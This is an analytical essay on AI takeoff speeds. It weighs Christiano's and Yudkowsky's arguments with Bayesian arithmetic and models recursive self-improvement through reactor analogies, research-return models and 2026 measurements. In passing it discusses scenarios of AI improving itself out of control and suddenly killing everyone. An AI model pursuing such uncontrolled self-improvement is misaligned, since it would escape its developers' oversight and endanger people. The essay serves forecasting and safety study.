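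The odds of a hypothesis are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. When new evidence arrives, we multiply these prior odds by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. If the human jump were three times as likely in a world where AI will jump as in a world where it won't, the odds would rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. A completely successful undercutting argument returns the factor to 1 and the probability to 10 per cent. Only rebutting evidence, which has a factor below 1, can lower the probability further.

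Christiano has also offered some rebutting evidence. In *paulfchristiano's shortform*, he guessed that large, general deep-learning systems would bring in about $1 billion in 2023. He imagined a believer in fast takeoff who thought AI's yearly impact before takeoff was equally likely to peak in any of the six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion. Revenue of $1 billion had already ruled out the lowest two. If gradualists had been sure that revenue would get that far, the evidence was one and a half times as likely on their view as on the fast-takeoff view. That would lower a 10 per cent probability of a jump to about 7 per cent, and revenue of $100 billion would lower it to under 4 per cent.

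Christiano chose this distribution on his opponents' behalf, and they might reject it, but this kind of argument can lower someone's confidence below where it started. Yudkowsky has conceded some evidence of this kind, granting in Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) that GPT-3's shallow abilities count somewhat in favor of a view close to Christiano's.

### How far can the human case move a forecaster?

In a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano reproduce, Christiano says that "the prior probability of the story I've told upper bounds the possible update". This is easy to misread, because the more probable the story is, the smaller the possible update. To put the reasoning in symbols, let D be a discontinuity in AI, G gradual progress in AI, E the human jump, and S Christiano's story about evolution.

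1. The Bayes factor for a discontinuity is P(E|D) divided by P(E|G), where P(E|D) means the probability of E if D is true.
2. If AI progress is gradual, the human jump could have happened because S is true or in some other way. So P(E|G) is at least P(S|G) multiplied by the probability of E when both S and G hold.
3. If S makes the human jump nearly certain, P(E|G) is at least about P(S|G).
4. P(E|D) cannot exceed 1, so the Bayes factor is at most about 1/P(S|G).

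| Probability of the story, if AI is gradual | Largest Bayes factor | Highest probability of a jump, starting from 10% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 11% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 27% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 53% | 81% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 69% | 90% |

So Christiano doesn't need to prove his story. Even if the story has only a 0.3 probability of being true, the human case can't raise a sceptic's credence above 27 per cent. Pope's claim of "no evidence" is much stronger, and if it rested only on a story of this kind, that story would have to be almost certain.

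These figures are upper limits. If human evolution had only a 50 per cent chance of being abrupt even in a world where AI will jump, the factor for a story at 0.3 falls to at most 1.7, which raises a probability of 10 per cent to at most 16 per cent.

The ceiling can also be too low, because the derivation assumes that the story almost guarantees the human jump. Christiano says only that we should not be surprised if simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at science or at accumulating culture. That is weaker than saying that evolution would find such changes and that they would transform the world, so the story may make the human jump less likely than the derivation assumes. If the story has a probability of 0.3 but the human jump has only an even chance given the story, the story contributes 0.15 to P(E|G), and the ceiling rises from 27 to 43 per cent.

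### What if the story came after the evidence?

Christiano wrote his account knowing how human evolution had turned out. That doesn't make the account false or change the probability of the facts it describes. But it makes that probability hard to estimate, because the formula uses the probability one would have assigned to the account without knowing about the human jump.

Suppose the story had only a 5 per cent probability before we knew about the human jump, and that if the story was false and AI progress was going to be gradual, the jump still had a 5 per cent chance of happening. The total chance of the jump was then just under 10 per cent. The story accounts for about half of that total, so its probability rises to 51 per cent once we know the jump happened. A reader who first meets the story at this point may put 0.51 into the formula and conclude that the human case can raise the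 probability of a discontinuity from 10 per cent to at most 18. The correct ceiling, using the total of just under 10 per cent, is 53 per cent. The 51 per cent figure already takes the human jump into account, so using it to dismiss the jump as evidence is circular.

Ngo already knew this when he put the biological half of Christiano's argument at 50 per cent, so that figure can't go straight into the table. Yudkowsky raises the same problem when he says that theories that constrain reality in a specific way, but excuse the few contradictory data points we have, often don't have very high prior probabilities.

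Evidence from elsewhere can justify a higher figure. Christiano points out that features of human technology which nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time, and AI Impacts found most of its jumps in such features. Biology could also provide evidence. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo says he would like more cases in which evolution plausibly missed an important leap, and suggests the origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, when many animal groups appeared within a short period. He also mentions invasive species and runaway sexual selection, but thinks these are better described as changes in what evolution was selecting for. That description supports Christiano's account, which depends on traits changing quickly when selection changes.

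Other explanations also count towards P(E|G), including ones nobody has thought of. Pope attributes the human jump to culture escaping a genetic bottleneck. If his explanation and Christiano's were each assigned a probability of 0.2 and could not both be true, P(E|G) would be at least 0.4, and the human case could raise a probability of 10 per cent to no more than 22 per cent. So refuting one explanation does not restore the full force of the evidence.

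### Several counterexamples, one excuse or many

Yudkowsky cites several cases, including humans, nuclear weapons and AlphaGo. Suppose a gradualist has a separate excuse for each of these three, and each excuse independently has a probability of 0.5. The chance that all three excuses hold is one in eight, so the cases together give a Bayes factor of at most 8, which would raise a prior of 10 per cent to 47 per cent. If a single excuse with a probability of 0.5 explains all three cases, the factor is at most 2, which would raise the same prior to at most 18 per cent.

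Christiano achieves some of this economy by explaining both humans and AlphaGo with the claim that progress jumps on measures nobody has pushed hard before. Nuclear weapons fit less easily, because governments wanted bigger explosions, and gradualists usually explain that jump by the new physics. Two independent excuses, each with a probability of 0.5, allow an update by a factor of at most 4, which gives a ceiling of 31 per cent. Each new excuse at 0.5 therefore doubles the largest possible update, unless it follows from something the gradualist had already said.

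Yudkowsky's technological examples are weaker evidence against gradualism because he chose them for being striking, and a search through all of history will find a few jumps even if jumps are rare. The examples also belong in the count that produced the prior, so a forecaster who has already counted nuclear weapons among the past jumps should not update on them again. Surveys of technology leave out the human case, so it has not already been counted in this way.

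### Yudkowsky's complaint

Yudkowsky calls Christiano's essay "one very long filibuster" on behalf of smoothness. He says it leaves readers to picture some technologies that progressed smoothly, probably in manufacturing industries with many competitors, and then points out how each argument for a jump could fail. At the end, he says, readers return to smoothness as though the essay had established it. He asks them to imagine a mirror-universe essay that takes fast takeoff as the default and painstakingly shows how each argument for slow takeoff might be wrong. Both essays could be right in every detail, so the method can't show which default to hold.

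Yudkowsky finds an argument from ignorance at the centre of Christiano's essay. As he reads it, Christiano argues that AI might not repeat the human pattern because evolution and AI development differ, then concludes that AI will follow a smooth pattern, though he has shown only that we don't know. Yudkowsky wants something more like an engineering account of which curves, relating investment to ability and ability to effects, combined to produce the human jump, and how the same curves would combine when people build AGI. He says he tried to reason this way in his earlier paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and he asks, half seriously, whether the demand is unfair.

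He adds that smoothness is a detailed forecast, although it sounds like the absence of a special assumption. For world output to double over four years before the decisive AI arrives, four conditions must hold. Somebody must build an AI general enough to transform the economy, that AI must not be general enough to improve itself out of control, businesses must adopt it despite regulation, and nobody may build anything much stronger in the meantime. If each condition had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be 24 per cent.

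This is a fair objection to the four-year doubling. It is much weaker against the looser claim that AI will stay near its past trends, because many different curves would satisfy that claim. Yudkowsky's own main scenario, in which output stays on trend until an AI suddenly kills everyone, is also a detailed forecast. He says his scenarios are only examples of how a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology can lack 95 per cent of the impact. One possible example is enough to show that this can happen, but not to make a jump the default.

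Christiano makes one clear mistake. To the suggestion that the arguments for a jump are weak separately but convincing together, he answers that each is consistent with continuous change, so none undermines it at all. But evidence can be consistent with a hypothesis and still count against it. Five heads in a row are consistent with a fair coin, but they are 32 times as likely if the coin has two heads. If five independent arguments for a jump each had a Bayes factor of only 1.5, their combined factor would be 7.6, enough to raise the probability of a jump from 10 per cent to 46 per cent. To resist that conclusion, Christiano would need to show that the factors are closer to 1 or that the arguments overlap.

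AI Impacts also takes the arguments for a jump one by one, but it starts from an explicit base rate and lists what would change its mind about most of them. Some of its replies go beyond undercutting. One argument for a jump is that once a developer has built a single AGI, making huge numbers of copies will be cheap. AI Impacts answers that almost all software is cheap to copy, so if cheap copying caused jumps, they would be common. A new audio player can spread to many machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was slightly worse.

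This reply gets its strength from the low base rate of jumps. If 1 per cent of technologies jump and half of all technologies are cheap to copy, then at most 2 per cent of the cheaply copied ones jump. But if only one technology in fifty has some feature, up to half of the technologies with that feature could jump and the overall rate could still be 1 per cent. The reply is therefore strong against arguments from common features but weak against arguments from features that may be peculiar to AGI.

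### The gradualist's answer

Gradualists say their default does have support. In a later discussion transcribed in Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Christiano says he expects future progress in a field to resemble its past progress. Batteries, solar panels, robots and microscopes have had many uneventful years. He thinks Yudkowsky must privately use much the same baseline, because otherwise Yudkowsky would be surprised every year by how boring most technologies are.

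Shah explains how such a baseline can be reasonable without any theory of AI. Suppose a random sentence generator produces the claim that Alice, a real homeowner you know nothing about, has a fake skeleton hidden in her house. You should give this less than a 10 per cent chance, because most people don't have one. Your estimate should rise a lot if you learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween, and to nearly 100 per cent if you see the skeleton. Shah starts with a probability of about 5 per cent that AI will make a jump of the kind Yudkowsky describes, and has not found a detail about AI that should change that estimate much.

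This is a good answer to the charge of arguing from ignorance. Base rates are for people who don't know the details, and Shah says the details could change his estimate radically. It also shows that the default depends on how past cases are counted, as does Shah's 5 per cent. The surveys of past technology gave figures from a few per cent to 24 per cent, depending on what they counted and over what period.

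Bensinger doubts that such counts matter. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he imagines an algorithm, unlike current methods, that can do scientific reasoning at a human level without enormous computing power. Whether it exists is a fact about the physical world, and he can't see how the low impact of most innovations bears on it. Shah replies that there may be an unknown reason why new discoveries so rarely have an immediate impact, and that we should expect that reason to keep applying until we learn otherwise. Bensinger accepts the form of this argument but thinks it carries little weight.

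Ngo suggests that even if steam engines have nothing in common with minds, old technologies could still show how rarely people make great leaps of insight and how often they exaggerate the difference between a new technology and an old one. Bensinger answers that neither fact would have helped anyone in 1800 estimate the power of a nuclear bomb.

He compares using base rates for all technologies to worrying that a bookshop won't have your book because most shops don't sell books. The comparison works because we know enough about bookshops to replace the rate for all shops with a better one. For AGI, the corresponding narrower class would be new kinds of general intelligence, which has only one member. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a rate from few cases, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. It gives a two-thirds chance of a jump if human evolution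 counts as a jump, and one-third if Christiano is right that it doesn't. These estimates depend almost entirely on the rule and the disputed classification.

Ngo proposes a reference class between these extremes. Computing power has been getting exponentially cheaper, so he would compare AI with other fields that depend directly on a resource whose price is falling exponentially, such as those that use DNA sequencing. Nobody in the debate had counted the jumps in those fields. Counting them would test the gradualist default better than adding more bridges and ships to the existing surveys.

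Holden Karnofsky, who also took part in the discussion, worries about applying Bensinger's reasoning to other cases. Many start-ups claim they are about to revolutionise an industry, and their claims also depend on facts about physics or chemistry that an outsider doesn't know. If he gave each of two hundred such claims a 5 per cent chance, he would expect ten revolutions. He says Peter Thiel has invested in many companies with grand plans for physical technology, but Karnofsky doesn't think any has come close to fulfilling them. To give AGI more than a 5 per cent chance, Karnofsky needs a reason that would not apply equally to all those companies, and the best he has is that general intelligence is "different".

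Yudkowsky and Bensinger can supply part of that reason: general intelligence, unlike coffee, for example, has already transformed the world once. But this mainly suggests that AGI will have an enormous effect, which Christiano already believes. They still need the example of humans, or a theory of intelligence, to show that the effect will come suddenly.

### Do both sides choose their comparisons afterwards?

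Christiano recognises that his appeals to history may look like "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with a different one. Yudkowsky objects more sharply, asking whether gradualism amounts to claiming that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, which are identified partly by checking how the coin landed.

Yudkowsky's example was Steve Jobs, who, he had heard, could not find anyone 90 per cent as good as himself to take over Apple. He argued that a gradualist should have expected close substitutes, given billions of people to choose from and unlimited money to offer. Ngo asked for a source and pointed out that Apple's share price looked healthy. Christiano said his gradualism was about technologies, not differences between people. Carl Shulman gave the best reply, because his method can be used without already knowing the answer. He started from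 measured distributions of ability and income, which imply that people near the top on several traits at once are extremely rare. Similar data led him to expect the leading technology firms to be months to a few years ahead of their followers.

Shah's response to Sempere's list of big jumps shows how hard it is to avoid deciding which jumps count after seeing them. He set aside the rise of petroleum because nobody had been trying to maximise the amount of oil in use, mass-produced cars because there had been little earlier effort to make cars quickly, and radar because more wartime effort naturally brought more progress. He accepted the printing press, and thought cheap aluminium was probably relevant to AI. He also sympathised with the objection that AI Impacts had made the history of radio look smooth by choosing a convenient curve. These judgements are reasonable, but he made them after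 Sempere had marked the cases as jumps.

Applying such exclusions only to the jumps makes jumps look rarer than they are. Suppose a gradualist excludes eight of the twelve big jumps that Sempere found among fifty technologies, because people had neglected those eight technologies. The remaining four jumps in fifty technologies give a rate of 8 per cent. But some of the thirty-eight technologies without big jumps must have been neglected too. If the same rule would exclude half of them, the correct rate is 4 in 23, or 17 per cent. Someone could avoid this error by sorting the technologies by how hard people were working on them, without knowing which had jumped, before counting the jumps.

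A version of Yudkowsky's complaint applies to his own argument. He sets aside the record of ordinary technologies because AGIs are "mostly like AGIs", which undercuts the evidence for gradual progress. If he succeeds, a forecaster returns to the view they would have held without that evidence. This alone gives them no reason to predict a jump, just as learning that a thermometer is unreliable gives no reason to predict cold. Yudkowsky does say that natural selection, humans and AGI form an obvious set, but he adds that the differences within it are too vast and the data too scarce for a proper base rate. Christiano asks why *Homo erectus* and present-day AI are not in the set as well.

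Suppose a forecaster with no usable base rate starts at 50 per cent. With Christiano's story at 0.3, the human case could raise that to at most 77 per cent. A second forecaster, who accepts a base rate of 10 per cent, could reach at most 27 per cent. A third, who thinks the base rate is as likely to apply as not, would start at 30 per cent and could reach at most 59 per cent. The three agree about human evolution and disagree only about whether bridges and batteries are evidence about AGI.

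The two sides' positions differ somewhat, however. Christiano's reference class has many members, and he uses it to make predictions that could turn out wrong in any year. Yudkowsky says he doesn't rely much on base rates in his own arguments, so he can't fairly be accused of choosing one that favors his view. But he has to rely on his theory of intelligence instead, and Christiano complains that it yields few predictions that can be checked before the end.

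### What is left after four rounds of rebuttal?

Ngo moved only slightly towards fast takeoff, even though his figures implied just a 15 per cent chance that Christiano's reply holds. He explained that his critique was the fourth level of an argument. The first level is the claim that AI will improve itself very fast, the second is the example of humans used to support it, and the third is Christiano's reply. Ngo said that a critique at the fourth level leaves little room to update on the original claim.

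Philosophers call an argument like Ngo's a defeater-defeater (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Defeaters in Epistemology*). Even a perfect one can only restore the support that the first defeater removed. Suppose the human case has a Bayes factor of 3 if Christiano's reply fails and 1 if it succeeds. A forecaster who starts at 10 per cent and gives the reply a 50 per cent chance of succeeding should end at 14 per cent. If Ngo persuades them that the chance is only 15 per cent, they should move to 20 per cent. If he proved that the reply fails, they should move to 25 per cent. A large change of mind about chimpanzees therefore changes the AI forecast only modestly.

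The same arithmetic limits how far Christiano can move this forecaster. If he completely won the argument about evolution, the forecaster would return to 10 per cent but go no lower. With these numbers, that argument can change the forecast by 15 percentage points. Both sides have put a great deal of effort into it, while much less careful work has gone into whether to start at 10 or 50 per cent.

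### When does the burden of proof move?

Weakening the evidence against gradual progress removes the support that evidence gave to predictions of a jump. If the default already had independent support, such as a count of comparable cases chosen without regard to which side they would favor, anyone who predicts a jump must again find evidence. Without such support, those who hold the default must still argue for it, however many counterexamples they have explained.

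An excuse for a counterexample weakens the evidence against the default more if it would have seemed likely to someone who had never heard of the counterexample, and if it firmly predicts what happened. A general rule that explains several counterexamples can remove most of their weight as evidence, provided its proponent also applies it to cases of gradual progress. A separate excuse for each counterexample removes much less, and a forecaster who needs many of them should begin to doubt the default.

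An explanation that weakens the evidence against the default can also support the default if it leads to a prediction that the other side would not make. Christiano's account of evolution implies that the abilities developers pursue will improve steadily, where Yudkowsky would have expected them to leap. If they do improve steadily, that is evidence against a jump, and those who predict one have a heavier burden of proof than they did before the chimpanzee example was raised.

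## Can AI that improves AI break a smooth trend?

Christiano expects the abilities that developers pursue to improve steadily. One of those abilities is AI research. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better and faster. Christiano argues that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes great at it. The mediocre AI will already have sped up research, so the great AI will continue a visible acceleration.

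In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that feedback does not work this way even in simple continuous models. His example is a nuclear reactor, whose output is hugely different at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. This factor is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. He also objects to the word "before". Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time in evolutionary terms. By analogy, the mediocre AI might come only a month before the great one.

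### A threshold can be sharp and still foreseen

When the factor is 0.999, one neutron leads on average to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, 0.998 in the one after, and so on. The chain eventually dies out, after a total of 1/(1 − 0.999), or 1,000, neutrons. When the factor is 1.001, each generation is 0.1% larger than the last. After 10,000 generations, the population is about 22,000 times its original size and still growing.

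These figures compare the two reactors after a very long time. Suppose that a source adds one neutron to each reactor in every generation:

| Generations | Neutrons when the factor is 0.999 | Neutrons when the factor is 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 21.9 million |

After 100 generations the reactors differ by only about 10 per cent. The gap widens over time, with no sudden change as the factor passes 1. How soon anyone notices depends on how far the factor is above 1 and how long a generation lasts. Neutron generations pass quickly, but developers need months to build a new generation of AI.

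The builders of the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, could predict when they would reach the threshold. They stacked graphite and uranium in layers and regularly measured the neutron activity near the centre. The activity is hard to extrapolate because it grows towards infinity as the multiplication factor approaches 1, but one divided by the activity falls towards zero. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, they divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the activity, plotted the result against the number of layers, and extended the curve to zero.

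An invented example, which ignores the radius, shows why this worked. Suppose the activity is 100 after thirty layers, 150 after forty and 300 after fifty. One divided by the activity has then fallen from 0.0100 to 0.0067 to 0.0033, so it will reach zero at sixty layers, and the chain reaction will sustain itself. Someone who looked only at the activity readings might instead guess 600 after sixty.

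The builders also put in strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, well before they reached the critical layer. Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success* reports that tests on the afternoon of 1 December showed the pile was rapidly approaching critical size, and that the crew soon laid the last layer. The next day, they drew out the cadmium rods while monitoring the multiplication factor, according to the Nuclear Museum.

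Yudkowsky is right that the almost critical pile came very shortly before the critical one and produced little power. It was still useful as a warning, because its builders knew from theory what to plot and had a way to hold the reaction back. For a similar warning to be useful in AI, researchers would need a comparable theory and means of control.

### Returns to research

A simple model of AI research has the same kind of threshold. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, the stock of computer chips is fixed, and doubling software quality doubles the research effort per day.

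If *r* is 1.2, doubling the quality of the software requires 2 to the power 1/1.2, or about 1.78, times as much total effort. But effort per day has also doubled, so each doubling takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long as the last. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling requires about 2.38 times as much total effort, so it takes 1.19 times as long as the last. In general, the ratio of each doubling time to the last is 2 to the power (1/*r* − 1), which equals 1 when *r* is 1.

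If the first doubling takes a year, later progress looks like this:

| *r* | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Years for 10 doublings | Years for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 | 164 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

When *r* is 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 9.2 years, whereas when *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last. These futures are very different, but neither involves a jump. Values of *r* just below and just above 1 are also hard to tell apart, since ten doublings take about 10.3 years when *r* is 0.99 and 9.7 years when it is 1.01.

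Software cannot improve without limit, so even if *r* starts above 1, it must eventually fall. The model also applies only once AI supplies the research effort, because better software does not increase the number of human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought, among other work, for the finding that past software progress was not strong enough to accelerate itself without the additional feedback from AI doing research.

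In models by Cunningham and colleagues, even complete automation of AI research doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. This contradicts a common assumption, which the mathematician I. J. Good expressed in 1965 when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause such an explosion.

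### Does AI overtake human researchers suddenly?

Before AI does all the research, it will do part of it. Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when the two are about equally fast. He asks why that should happen only when AI can double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than when it takes about a year. Total progress is the human contribution plus a faster-growing AI contribution, so the curve bends quite quickly when the two are equal, but it does not jump. He compares this to cultural evolution, which he says would naturally have overtaken genetic evolution when it became equally fast. Yudkowsky asks when in our ancestors' history that happened. Nobody has a common measure of cultural and genetic evolution, and he doubts one exists for AI research either.

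Christiano also assumes that human and AI contributions add up. Suppose instead that a project consists of 100 days of human work, all of it necessary, and that AI can do some of the tasks instantly. If AI does half the work, the project takes 50 days and research is twice as fast. At 98 per cent, research is 50 times as fast, and at 99 per cent it is 100 times as fast. Going from 98 to 99 per cent therefore doubles the speed, while going from 50 to 51 per cent raises it by only about 2 per cent. Steady growth in the share of work that AI can do could therefore cause a late surge in research speed.

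Christiano answers that by the time people leave the process, they will be improving the results modestly rather than holding everything up. This is plausible where a firm can choose when to remove people. If a human check makes an experiment 5 per cent better but takes 90 per cent of the time, the firm will probably drop it long before AI can check equally well. But the firm can't drop a step that the law requires or that only people can do. Yudkowsky doubts that Christiano's description fits how cars replaced horses or how computers overtook people at Go.

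### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* includes AI-assisted research in a larger model of the economy. He measures AI systems by effective compute, the computing power used to train them, adjusted for improvements in software. He estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks than one that can do 20 per cent of them. His estimates range from ten times to a billion times as much, and are most concentrated around ten thousand times.

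In Davidson's model, investors spend more as AI becomes more impressive, and AI takes over more of the research on software and chips. His central forecast was that AI would take about three years to go from 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them, and that superintelligence would follow in another one to twelve months. He put full automation at around 2043, but that date is a separate result from the speed of the transition.

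As a rough calculation, suppose 20,000 researchers currently double the quality of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If ideas become a hundred times harder to find by the time AGI exists, a doubling will take 4 million researcher-years. But training an AGI takes far more computing power than running one, so a developer might run 100 million copies on a tenth of the computers that trained it. Those copies could do the work within a month if it can all be done in parallel.

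That condition matters because experiments also need computers. Davidson allows for such bottlenecks with a standard formula from economics. If research labour *L* and computing power *K* are equally important, research output is (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Davidson uses a value of −0.5. In this example, if both inputs start at 1 and computing power stays there, unlimited labour raises output from 1 to only 4. If ρ were zero, unlimited labour would give unlimited output.

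Scenarios without an explosive phase are possible in Davidson's model, but they require very strong bottlenecks, work that is very hard to do in parallel, or cautious assumptions about several other things at once. The forecast of three years also depends on a smooth relation between effective compute and ability. Someone who expects a new kind of AI to work much better with the same computing power, as Yudkowsky does, has a reason to reject that relation. The model assumes the relation, so its results can't be used as evidence for it.

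### What could stop the feedback?

The strongest objection to a software-driven explosion is that the supply of chips may limit it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10 per cent into final training runs. If AI researchers need experiments as much as human researchers do, adding millions of them without adding computers will help much less than adding them to a laboratory with spare capacity. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

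Better software may also need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which ability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of software quality and training compute. If training compute is 100, raising software quality from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing unless training compute also increases. Evidence that past software advances helped most at large scale makes a weaker version of this limit plausible.

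AI might also be much better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose training a model requires two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Halving the compute for that step cuts the total by a quarter, and even reducing it to zero cuts the total only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which feedback is strong for a while and then fades because the other step has become the bottleneck.

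These objections limit how far the feedback goes, but not all of them imply a gradual start. Even a short growth spurt could put one developer well ahead. The spurt could also be uneven across abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might accelerate at tasks with easily checked results, such as coding and mathematics, while the abilities that most of the economy needs improve much more slowly.

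### What should researchers measure?

The Chicago builders knew what to plot against the number of layers. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes an equivalent for AI, which resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. It depends on three quantities:

- *a*, how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of further AI research
- χ, the fraction of that gain that survives testing and other delays and reaches the next system
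- σ, how much harder the same improvement makes further progress

The reproduction number is χ × *a*/σ. Above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Below 1, they fade.

Suppose a gain in ability could raise research productivity by 30 per cent, but half of this is lost before the next system, and further progress has become 20 per cent harder. The reproduction number is 0.5 × 0.30/0.20, or 0.75. If the laboratory finds a faster way to check AI-written research and keeps 80 per cent of the gain, the number rises to 1.2. This crosses the threshold of 1 without a more capable AI, so someone watching only test scores would not have foreseen the change.

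In Burtsev's basic model, more spending can speed up AI progress without changing the reproduction number, because it speeds up the gains and the rise in difficulty equally. The speed of progress is therefore not good evidence for or against self-sustaining feedback. Laboratories that learn from each other can also cross the threshold of 1 together when neither would alone. If each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's, the combined number is 1.1.

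The length of a development cycle limits how fast AI can improve AI. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, a gain can double at most every six months, however much the laboratory spends. This makes Yudkowsky's gap of a month or an hour hard to reach as long as each improvement requires a new training run. But he imagines an AI that can read its own code and test changes on copies of itself, which could make the cycle much shorter.

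Burtsev also simulated what happens as feedback gets stronger and further research gets harder. He set the case with no feedback so that AGI arrives after 24 years:

| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the second row, the reproduction number stays below 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. In the third, the number rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AGI. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate different outcomes, so the dates are not forecasts. But the examples show that growing difficulty can make the threshold at 1 less sharp, since feedback already matters a lot just below it and may last only a short time just above it.

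### How strong was the feedback in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether AI research had crossed the threshold. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They assumed that software efficiency and research effort had each been tripling every year, which makes the return to research, their counterpart of *r*, equal to 1. They estimated from past models that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The feedback can sustain itself only if those points roughly double research effort, so they put the threshold at about 15 per cent more effort per point.

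Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had mixed results on whether AI helped software engineers, and one found that it slowed them down. By 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. That is well below 15 per cent, which would have made them about nine times as productive.

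Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers and got a figure of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Research also depends on computers, so making people more productive raises total research effort by less than their productivity gain.

The threshold itself is uncertain, however, because estimates of software progress vary widely. If the other assumptions stay the same, their formula gives:

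| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate as high as ten times a year. If that estimate and Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity are both right, the feedback was already strong enough to cross the threshold. With METR's survey figures, the feedback is too weak in every row. The conclusion that AI research had not crossed the threshold is therefore reasonable but uncertain.

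The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, so the latest gains may be larger. If each of the first eight points had added 4 per cent and each of the last eight had added 14 per cent, the total would still be close to fourfold, but the newest models would be almost at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has been growing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

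Other evidence they report points the same way. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of research. In tests of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64 per cent of the time, up from half the time for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. A company has little reason to move so much computing power to AI assistants unless it finds them useful, but the figure doesn't measure how much faster its research became.

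AI systems' performance was still uneven. They did better than people given 8 to 40 hours on some optimisation problems, but often failed at complex debugging. One would expect this pattern before progress speeds up suddenly in the parts of research that are easiest to check, but it is weaker evidence that AI could take over the whole process.

### Why most feedback loops stay small

AI Impacts observed in 2018 that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate the world. Engineers use computers to design better computers, and machine tools to make better machine tools, but people still do much of the work and each improvement tends to be harder than the last. AI Impacts therefore asked for a strong reason to expect AI to be different. It said quantitative models of the relevant variables might provide one if they suggested very fast growth.

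This is a good argument against predicting an explosion merely because AI can help with AI research, and historical evidence supports it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, technologies from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. But in those industries, better products did not provide more researchers. The historical record is therefore strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the product can do the research itself.

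The models that AI Impacts asked for now exist, and the 2026 estimate falls below the threshold, which supports AI Impacts' scepticism about the present. However, forecasters no longer have to rely on how often feedback loops have dominated in the past, because they can estimate the strength of the loop in which AI improves AI and track how it changes.

### Could feedback cause a jump by itself?

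In the simple model, where software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort, each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before, however large *r* is. This is because research effort per day has only doubled, and the next doubling needs at least as much additional work as the last.

So if world output followed this curve, the takeoff would always count as slow under Christiano's test. The doubling before the first one-year doubling would take less than two years, so output would already have doubled over a complete four-year interval. An intelligence explosion of this kind would be extremely fast but still consistent with Christiano's default.

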